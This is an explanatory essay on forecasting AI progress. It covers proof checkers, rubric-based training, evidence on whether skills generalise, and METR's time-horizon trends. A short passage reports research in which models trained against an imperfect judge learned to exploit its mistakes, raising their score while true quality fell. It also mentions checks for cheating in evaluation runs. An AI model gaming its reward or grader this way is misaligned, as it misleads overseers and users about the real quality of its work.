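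Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that in August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Six percent of them credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Automatic checking explains part of this. Models can train on huge numbers of attempts without a person marking them, and mathematicians can trust a long proof that nobody has had time to read. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is much shorter than the proof. In a search with thousands of agents, checked intermediate results would also let one agent build on another's work without repeating it.

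But checking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the discovery of the local smoothing proof to October 18 and its translation into Lean to the next day. The Navier–Stokes proof also existed before GPT-6 Astra put it into checkable form. The models found both arguments first, so they must have been good at picking promising ideas without a checker approving every step. That ability came partly from centuries of human mathematics in the training text, and training with automatic checks may have helped too. Human ideas may also have contributed more directly. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

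If easy checking were the main cause, AI should also have done best on the results that are easiest to check. Counterexamples are usually easy to check, because one is enough to refute a general claim. Yet djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes another case that fits this explanation poorly, the search for elliptic curves of high rank (roughly, equations with an unusually rich set of rational solutions). A computer can easily check the solutions once someone has found them. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, but they used a technique that a mathematician had pioneered in 2006. P versus NP was also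 still open in late November, although the same proof checkers are available for it.

Constitutive rules therefore made it possible to train AI to a very high level in mathematics, as Floridi predicted, but solving a problem still requires finding the right sequence of moves among an enormous number of legal ones. Search and self-play were enough to do this in chess, but AI has also needed human text in mathematics and still hasn't solved some problems.

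### Work without such rules

No program can check whether a medical consultation went well or an essay is worth reading. Floridi still expected AI to learn such work from historical and hybrid data. He cited a system that, after training on only 14,884 scans, matched or beat specialists at deciding which eye patients to refer for treatment, and another, trained on records from over 1.3 million children's medical visits, that diagnosed common illnesses about as well as experienced paediatricians. But he proposed that without constitutive rules, which define an activity as the rules of chess define chess, a machine can't make data equivalent to the real thing, and so can't improve by itself as AlphaZero did.

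Developers have since found a partial way around this. DeepSeek uses rubrics, written lists of what a good answer should contain, instead of a single score from a model that imitates human raters. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give points for asking how long the pain has lasted and for telling the patient when to call an ambulance, and deduct them for naming a drug without mentioning its risks. A model reads the answer, reasons about it and grades it against the rubric. Training then works much as it does with a proof checker.

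In DeepSeek's version, the same network writes and grades the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says they require only a small set of human judgements. But the network may have the same blind spots when grading as when writing, so it could easily miss its own mistakes.

Medicine offers some evidence that rubrics help. For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote grading criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, using a separate rubric for each. It scored over a quarter higher on part of HealthBench than a model trained with simple overall ratings. However, HealthBench also grades by rubric, so the result mainly shows that training with rubrics makes a model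 better at satisfying rubrics, and it leaves open whether patients would be healthier.

The gap between the score and the goal can widen as training goes on. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models against an imperfect imitation of a judge, then scored the results with the original judge. Both scores rose at first, but after enough training, scores from the imitation kept rising while scores from the original judge fell, because the models had learned to exploit the imitation's mistakes. Proof checkers are almost immune to this problem because a proof that passes is valid, but an answer can meet every item in a rubric and still be bad advice.

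Essays are harder still to grade, since good readers disagree and part of an essay's value is that it differs from others. A rubric can reward a clear thesis and accurate facts, but a dull essay can have both. Bestvater and colleagues found that the habits of AI writing are spreading across the web. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023, and the formula "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as frequent. They attribute such habits to kinds of writing over-represented in the training text. Graders who reward polished-sounding prose might strengthen these habits, although the study didn't test this.

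Rubrics now let developers apply reinforcement learning to work that has no constitutive rules, which has weakened Floridi's limit in practice but not removed it. A rubric is a constraining rule. It excludes unacceptable answers but can't supply the facts that would show which acceptable answer is best. In medicine those facts come from patients. A model can practise on millions of simulated consultations and get much better at using what doctors already know, but it won't learn from them how a particular tumour responds to a new drug. If the measure is survival after five years, developers have to wait five years for the result.

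## Generality: whether skill at one task carries over to others

Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. How much its gains in these fields matter for other work depends on whether skill at one task carries over to another.

Some forecasters treat capability as a single quantity that rises across all tasks together. Others think an AI has separate skills that developers have to build one by one. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham calls these two possible worlds "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are independent, and models improve at many tasks at once only because customers want many things and developers do the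 work for each.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023) that developers can use computing power for anything, but that knowledge is specific, so knowing about French literature won't help an AI design a rocket. He therefore expected many AIs with different strengths. He also expected performance on many tasks to level off near the human level, once models had learned what people know.

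The choice between these views matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. Suppose models have become much better at mathematics and programming, but nobody has tested their bookkeeping. A forecaster who believes in a single general ability will expect their bookkeeping to have improved too. One who believes in separate skills will want to know whether developers have trained them for it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

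The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the single-quantity view into numbers. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, because early models score near zero on them and later ones all score near 100%. To compare models over longer periods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks together. They used a formula much like those that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

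expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has one unknown number and each benchmark has two, about 250 in all. A program adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The program uses no information about release dates, compute or developers. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

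Two of these benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a test of programming on unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose system A takes only WeirdML and scores 39%, while system B takes only ARC-AGI and scores 72%. Rearranging the formula gives the capability of each from its score s:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

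This comes to about 140 for A and 150 for B. The original formula then predicts how each would do on the test it didn't take.

| System | Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 39% (actual) | about 25% (predicted) |
| B | 150 | about 59% (predicted) | 72% (actual) |

In practice the program also has to estimate the difficulties and slopes, which it can do because many models take several of the same tests.

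The predictions depend on the assumption that one value of C applies to both tests. If the developer of system B had trained it on visual puzzles and neglected programming, 59% would be too high. The bookkeeping forecast has the same weakness. Suppose a model with a capability of 150 scores 20% on a bookkeeping test with a slope of 0.1, which puts the test's difficulty at about 164. A later model reaches 164 on the index through gains in mathematics and programming. A forecaster who treats capability as one quantity will predict that it scores 50% in bookkeeping, while one who believes in separate skills has no reason to predict a score far from 20%.

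The single number fits the existing scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 81% of the variation on average, although the program had already used these scores in the fit. Some errors formed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

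### A general factor in benchmark scores

The index takes a single quantity for granted, but researchers can also test whether scores behave as if there were one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor lay behind all of them. Factor analysis measures how much of the variation in a set of scores a few hidden quantities could account for. In the simplest case, k tests all correlate with one another to the same degree r, and the largest component accounts for a share of

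(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 give 55%, and ten unrelated tests give 10%.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied factor analysis to 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, since none of the 12 measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired by training on similar material.

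Others have since found a general factor in different data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the variation it accounted for. Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026. Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

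| Source | Systems | Tests | Share of largest factor | Share after removing the effect of release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Not reported |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% | Not reported |

The shares aren't strictly comparable. Zhu's cover only the variation that the tests have in common, and several of the 96 systems are the same model with different settings. Krakauer's share had to be at least 20% because there were only five tests. But everyone who has looked for a general factor in these scores has found a large one.

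### Shared ability or shared effort

A general factor shows that scores rise together, but not why. If one team at a company adds ten points to each new model's mathematics score, and another team adds ten points to its translation score, the two scores will correlate perfectly even if neither team's work helps the other.

A wide range of release dates pushes up the correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI mentions this problem when discussing its own finding of a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. To correct for it, Krakauer and Zhu fitted a time trend to each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below the trend. The general factor shrank but remained dominant. The size of the change is very uncertain in Zhu's data, with a plausible range from a small increase in the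 factor's share to a fall of 33 percentage points.

Models of the same age can still differ in ways that affect all their scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied a leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Rich companies can afford larger models, better data and more staff for every skill, so their models would beat others of the same age at most things even if the skills were completely separate.

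Still, if a larger model is better at everything, that is a useful kind of generality, because the developer pays once, for more parameters and text, and gets many skills. Forecasters need to know whether recent gains still come from scaling in this way, and there are some signs that they do so less than before. Krakauer divided the models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. The largest factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers were mostly scaling up pretraining. It accounted for 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun training them to reason. That last group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be chance. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still had a dominant factor.

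Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI also found a sign that skills are separate. After the general component, it produced a second, much weaker one, with positive weights on office tasks and computer use and negative weights on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. He finds stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, which they would need less of if skills carried over freely.

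A forecaster may only care how well one number predicts a new score, whatever the cause of the correlations. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and computer-based work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with other statistical methods. The average therefore predicts scores about as well as three factors do, at least for tasks like those already on the leaderboard. The test doesn't show that exam scores alone predict professional work, because the eleven benchmarks always included other work benchmarks.

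### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

François Chollet thinks benchmark scores measure the wrong thing, however well they correlate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence. A developer can get almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or built-in rules. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at tasks it hasn't prepared for. If two players start with the same knowledge, and one needs ten practice games to reach a certain standard while the other needs ten million, the first is more intelligent. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, which counts against it by this measure.

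Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test whether skill carries over to new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both have this form. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

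AI systems improved very quickly in 2026 on both of the newer tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to the model.

The set-up made a large difference to scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly on these simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. With these changes, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from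 30% to 100% by placing it in an agent system, software that manages a model's memory, tools and instructions.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they learned in training. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it has quickly picked up a new skill. It is harder to judge how intelligent this makes the model by Chollet's definition, because the trillions of tokens in pretraining also count as experience, and people outside the companies don't know how many similar puzzles the models had practised on. Efficiency also includes cost. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, plots each score against the cost per task on its *Leaderboard*. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard set-up cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

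The ARC-AGI-2 competition also shows how hard it is to design a test of generality. The teams built their systems to solve this kind of puzzle, so a winning system may be no use for drafting a contract. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, until programmers wrote programs that played chess well but could do nothing else.

### Mitchell's fallacies and uneven ability

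In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, published in 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four assumptions that she thought had made forecasters overconfident:

- Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any advance on a narrow task is progress toward the general kind.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
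- Words like "learn" and "understand" mean the same thing for a program as for a person.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine doesn't need a body to have it.

Mitchell considered all four to be fallacies. She cited Hubert Dreyfus against the idea of a continuum, along with his brother Stuart, who said that treating each advance as a step toward general intelligence was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Deep Blue fits the comparison because its victory over Kasparov led to better chess programs but did little for other parts of AI.

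Skill carries over between tasks more in language models than in chess programs. Training them to predict the next word improved translation, summarising and question answering together, and general models soon overtook many of the specialised programs that had led in those tasks.

Mitchell's point about easy and hard tasks has held up better. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, mostly from 2025, three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only images of the boxes and 0.99 with both images and text. Eleven people who worked from images, without a record of their moves, averaged 0.96 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one.

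A pattern-matching test poses a bigger problem for the idea of a single scale. People solved about 81% of the puzzles when the patterns were pictures, but only about 43% when they were strings of symbols. The models did better with symbols. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each test the same difficulty for everyone who takes it, so if symbols are harder than pictures for people, they should be harder for machines too. The human samples were small, and the picture and symbol versions used different puzzles, but a reversal this large suggests that one scale can't describe both people and machines. A model that passes the human level on the index has therefore not passed it on every task.

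Newer models may be better at reading images, but their abilities are still uneven. By late 2026 AI could settle famous problems in mathematics, yet the leading models didn't meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Mitchell's warning about words also applies to benchmarks, which are often named for broader abilities than they measure. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measured the intended ability.

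### Whether training in mathematics and code carries over

Researchers can train a model on one skill and test it on others to separate shared ability from shared effort, which correlations can't do. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained copies of a single model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general ability.

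Also in 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of problem. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on a different kind of problem. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables, they needed training on that same kind of problem. The researchers noted that pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three. Reinforcement learning may partly teach a model to use what it learned in pretraining, for example by checking its work or trying another approach when one fails. Such habits would help in any subject the model learned about in pretraining, but they wouldn't supply missing knowledge.

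If this is right, gains in mathematics and code should help most with work that people have written about at length, such as legal research or data analysis. They should help less with work that people learn on the job. The experiments are only a rough guide, because the models were much smaller than the leading ones and most of the tests had definite answers, unlike many of the decisions involved in running a shop.

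### The expectation of narrow tools

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has produced systems that can each do many kinds of task, though in the 2010s it was reasonable to expect only narrow tools. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for Go, could beat any person at that game but do nothing else. One public model can now write software, work on research mathematics and learn an unfamiliar game, without a separate network for each.

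Timothy B. Lee predicted in Understanding AI that performance would level off near the limits of human knowledge. That prediction has also failed in mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that no person had proved. But he made an exception for chess, because its rules are simple and the player can see the whole board, and mathematics is similar in this respect. His prediction may still hold for inventing a product or running an organisation, where progress depends on slow trial and error in the world.

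He was right that knowledge is specific, and much of what companies know isn't in any public text. Developers have responded by paying for data and practice tasks from one industry after another. In his essay for Epoch AI, Burnham doubts that this approach has any limit in principle. A model trained on enough separate skills would seem general to the people using it. But if skills carry over only a little, developers have to pay for each improvement, and broad progress will last only as long as revenue and investment keep growing.

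The evidence supports a forecast between 20% and 50% for the bookkeeping test, probably nearer to 50%, since textbooks are full of accounting rules and worked examples. The index is much less useful for predicting performance at a job like managing a particular factory, where the staff learned by experience and wrote little down. A forecaster would do better to test models on that job directly.

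## Extending trends in measured performance

Some forecasters measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against release dates, fit a line and extend it. They leave aside compute, data and theories of intelligence. They don't have to know which causes of progress matter, but they need a measure that keeps its meaning as systems improve and some reason to expect the trend to continue.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the systems' time horizons, measured in human working time.

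### How METR measures the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR's staff assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. They pay professionals with about five years of experience to do each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a one-hour attempt and a four-hour attempt give two hours.
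3. An AI with software tools tries each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. The staff fit a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. They read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

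Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length. More capable systems have a higher α, and β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. With t in minutes, those two points give β = 0.565 and α = 4.01. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

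A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's odds on any one task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in human working time, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so a regular employee might finish a two-hour task much faster.

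In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons equalled about two doublings. AI would therefore take another 14 months to succeed 80% of the time at tasks it could do half the time. Ord suggested that an AI may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If so, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

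### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They expected AI to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings, or a little under four years at the seven-month rate.

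METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The table gives the revised figures and includes a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

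| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

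On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Huxiu had put the same model's horizon at only 12 hours, so the figure may depend heavily on which tasks the model attempts.

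To extend the line, a forecaster multiplies today's horizon by 2^(m/d), where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2^(24/7), or about 11, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 2^6, or 64. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about eleven working weeks at the slower rate and well over a working year at the faster one.

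Top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a fairly steady number of points each year instead of doubling. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since. In September 2026, it estimated a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, 16 points above GPT-5, which was released about a year earlier. By November, Epoch AI listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, above the earlier trend. A model's score can change after its release because new results alter the whole scale.

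### Reading the scales

People tend to read both measures as percentages. METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold.

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans need for a task. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine the relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose much as METR assumed. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than a tenfold increase outside that range. The leading models progressed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the choice of tasks.

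Benchmark percentages mislead because they follow an S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in the index's formula, a series of models, each ten points more capable than the last, might score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone watching the percentages would see progress speed up and then slow down, although capability rose evenly. The last step adds only seven percentage points, but it cuts errors by more than half.

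The index corrects for this, but its units come from the same formula. With a different formula, the same test results could produce a curve instead of a straight line.

### Why the line should continue

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume pointed out that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone can't prove it, because a trend could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't prove it either. Someone who argues that a trend will continue because trends usually have is already assuming that the future will resemble the past. This is the problem of induction. Bertrand Russell illustrated it with a chicken that expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, but who one day kills it instead.

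Hume's doubt applies equally to every forecast, including the forecast that progress will stop. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's version is more relevant in practice. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits two incompatible predictions about later ones. Similarly, METR's results fit both a time horizon that keeps doubling and one that doubles until 2027 and then levels off.

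METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the trend could still turn out to be S-shaped.

Forecasters also have to decide which past cases resemble the present one, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Other technologies are a mixed guide. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested simple rules on cost data for 62 technologies and found that assuming a steady exponential fall worked almost as well as the best rule. The speed record for jet aircraft, however, rose for three decades and has stood at about 3,530 kilometres an hour since 1976.

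Even within METR's data, the choice of starting date has a large effect. The table uses the doubling times from the January revision.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300-fold |

The longest series has the most data, but the shortest may better reflect current methods. From Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, the three rates predict horizons of about 16, 27 and 57 hours ten months later. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is between the last two predictions. The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison is rough, but the rate from the longest series seems to have been the least accurate.

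### The first-step fallacy

A trend in performance can continue without leading to the goal the forecaster expects. In a 2012 paper, Hubert Dreyfus discussed the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that an early success is a step towards some goal and that more of the same will reach it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards reaching the moon. In computer chess, for example, forecasters who extended the trend correctly predicted better play, but the improvement never led to general intelligence.

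The same objection applies to forecasts that extend the time horizon from software tasks to jobs in general. Predicting that AI will handle month-long programming tasks requires only that the measured trend continue, but predicting that AI will then be able to run a company also assumes that running one is like a very long programming task. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. That is evidence against Dreyfus for work that researchers can break into scored tasks, but weak evidence about other kinds of work.

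### Steady inputs and breaks in the trend

Forecasters can answer some of these doubts by explaining what causes the trend. If developers add compute, data and better algorithms at a steady rate, ability should also grow steadily, and the trend should change only when these causes do.

The break around 2010 partly supports this reply. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the compute used in notable training runs had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Performance changed soon after. In an annual image-recognition contest, the winner's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011 and about 16% in 2012, when AlexNet won. A straight line through the first two results would have given 24% for 2012. But researchers began using so much more compute because they had discovered that neural networks ran well on graphics chips and kept improving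 with size, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

The break in 2024 fits the reply less well, because total training compute did not suddenly start growing faster. Developers instead put more of their compute into reinforcement learning and into answering questions. Both inputs grew very quickly from a small base, so a forecaster who counts them separately can explain the break, but only by choosing the inputs after seeing the result. This explanation does imply that progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a developer's budget, because it can then grow no faster than the budget. By November 2026 there was no clear sign of a slowdown.

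The Epoch index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, which is some evidence that AI progress accelerated, but the two measures aren't fully independent. Both rely heavily on tasks that a program can check, and reinforcement learning improves performance most on those tasks. If other skills improved more slowly, both measures would overstate the acceleration.

There may have been another break in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the capabilities index. The central estimate is that progress accelerated 1.9-fold, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3-fold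 to 3-fold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. dprkay (2026) redrew the published chart in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong and found that the points also fit a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, adds to the total every year.

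### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + ...) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The predicted horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, used this kind of curve.

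There is a serious argument for an infinite time horizon. An AI that matched human experts at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. Growth with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is coming, growth must become faster than exponential before it arrives. Longer tasks may also demand fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills a two-year project requires, whereas a one-minute task and a one-hour task can require very different skills. None of this shows that growth has already become faster than exponential.

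The hyperbola fitted poorly up to March 2025. That August, tdko called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. But in the same month, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that doubling times were about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks more like acceleration.

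A single bend in the trend in 2024 could produce the same sequence, since each year's estimate includes more models trained with the new methods. In that case the doubling time should now stay roughly constant, whereas it should keep shortening if acceleration is continuing. The latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no shorter than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024. This is only weak evidence for a single bend, because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

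### Test tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure for using contrived programming tasks and for basing human completion times on a very small, biased sample of the researchers' own peers. METR has acknowledged much of the problem with the tasks. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found in experiments that AI does worse on messier tasks. AI performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

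The November update included some work of this kind. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks, and the grades are too coarse, to draw a trend line for judgement.

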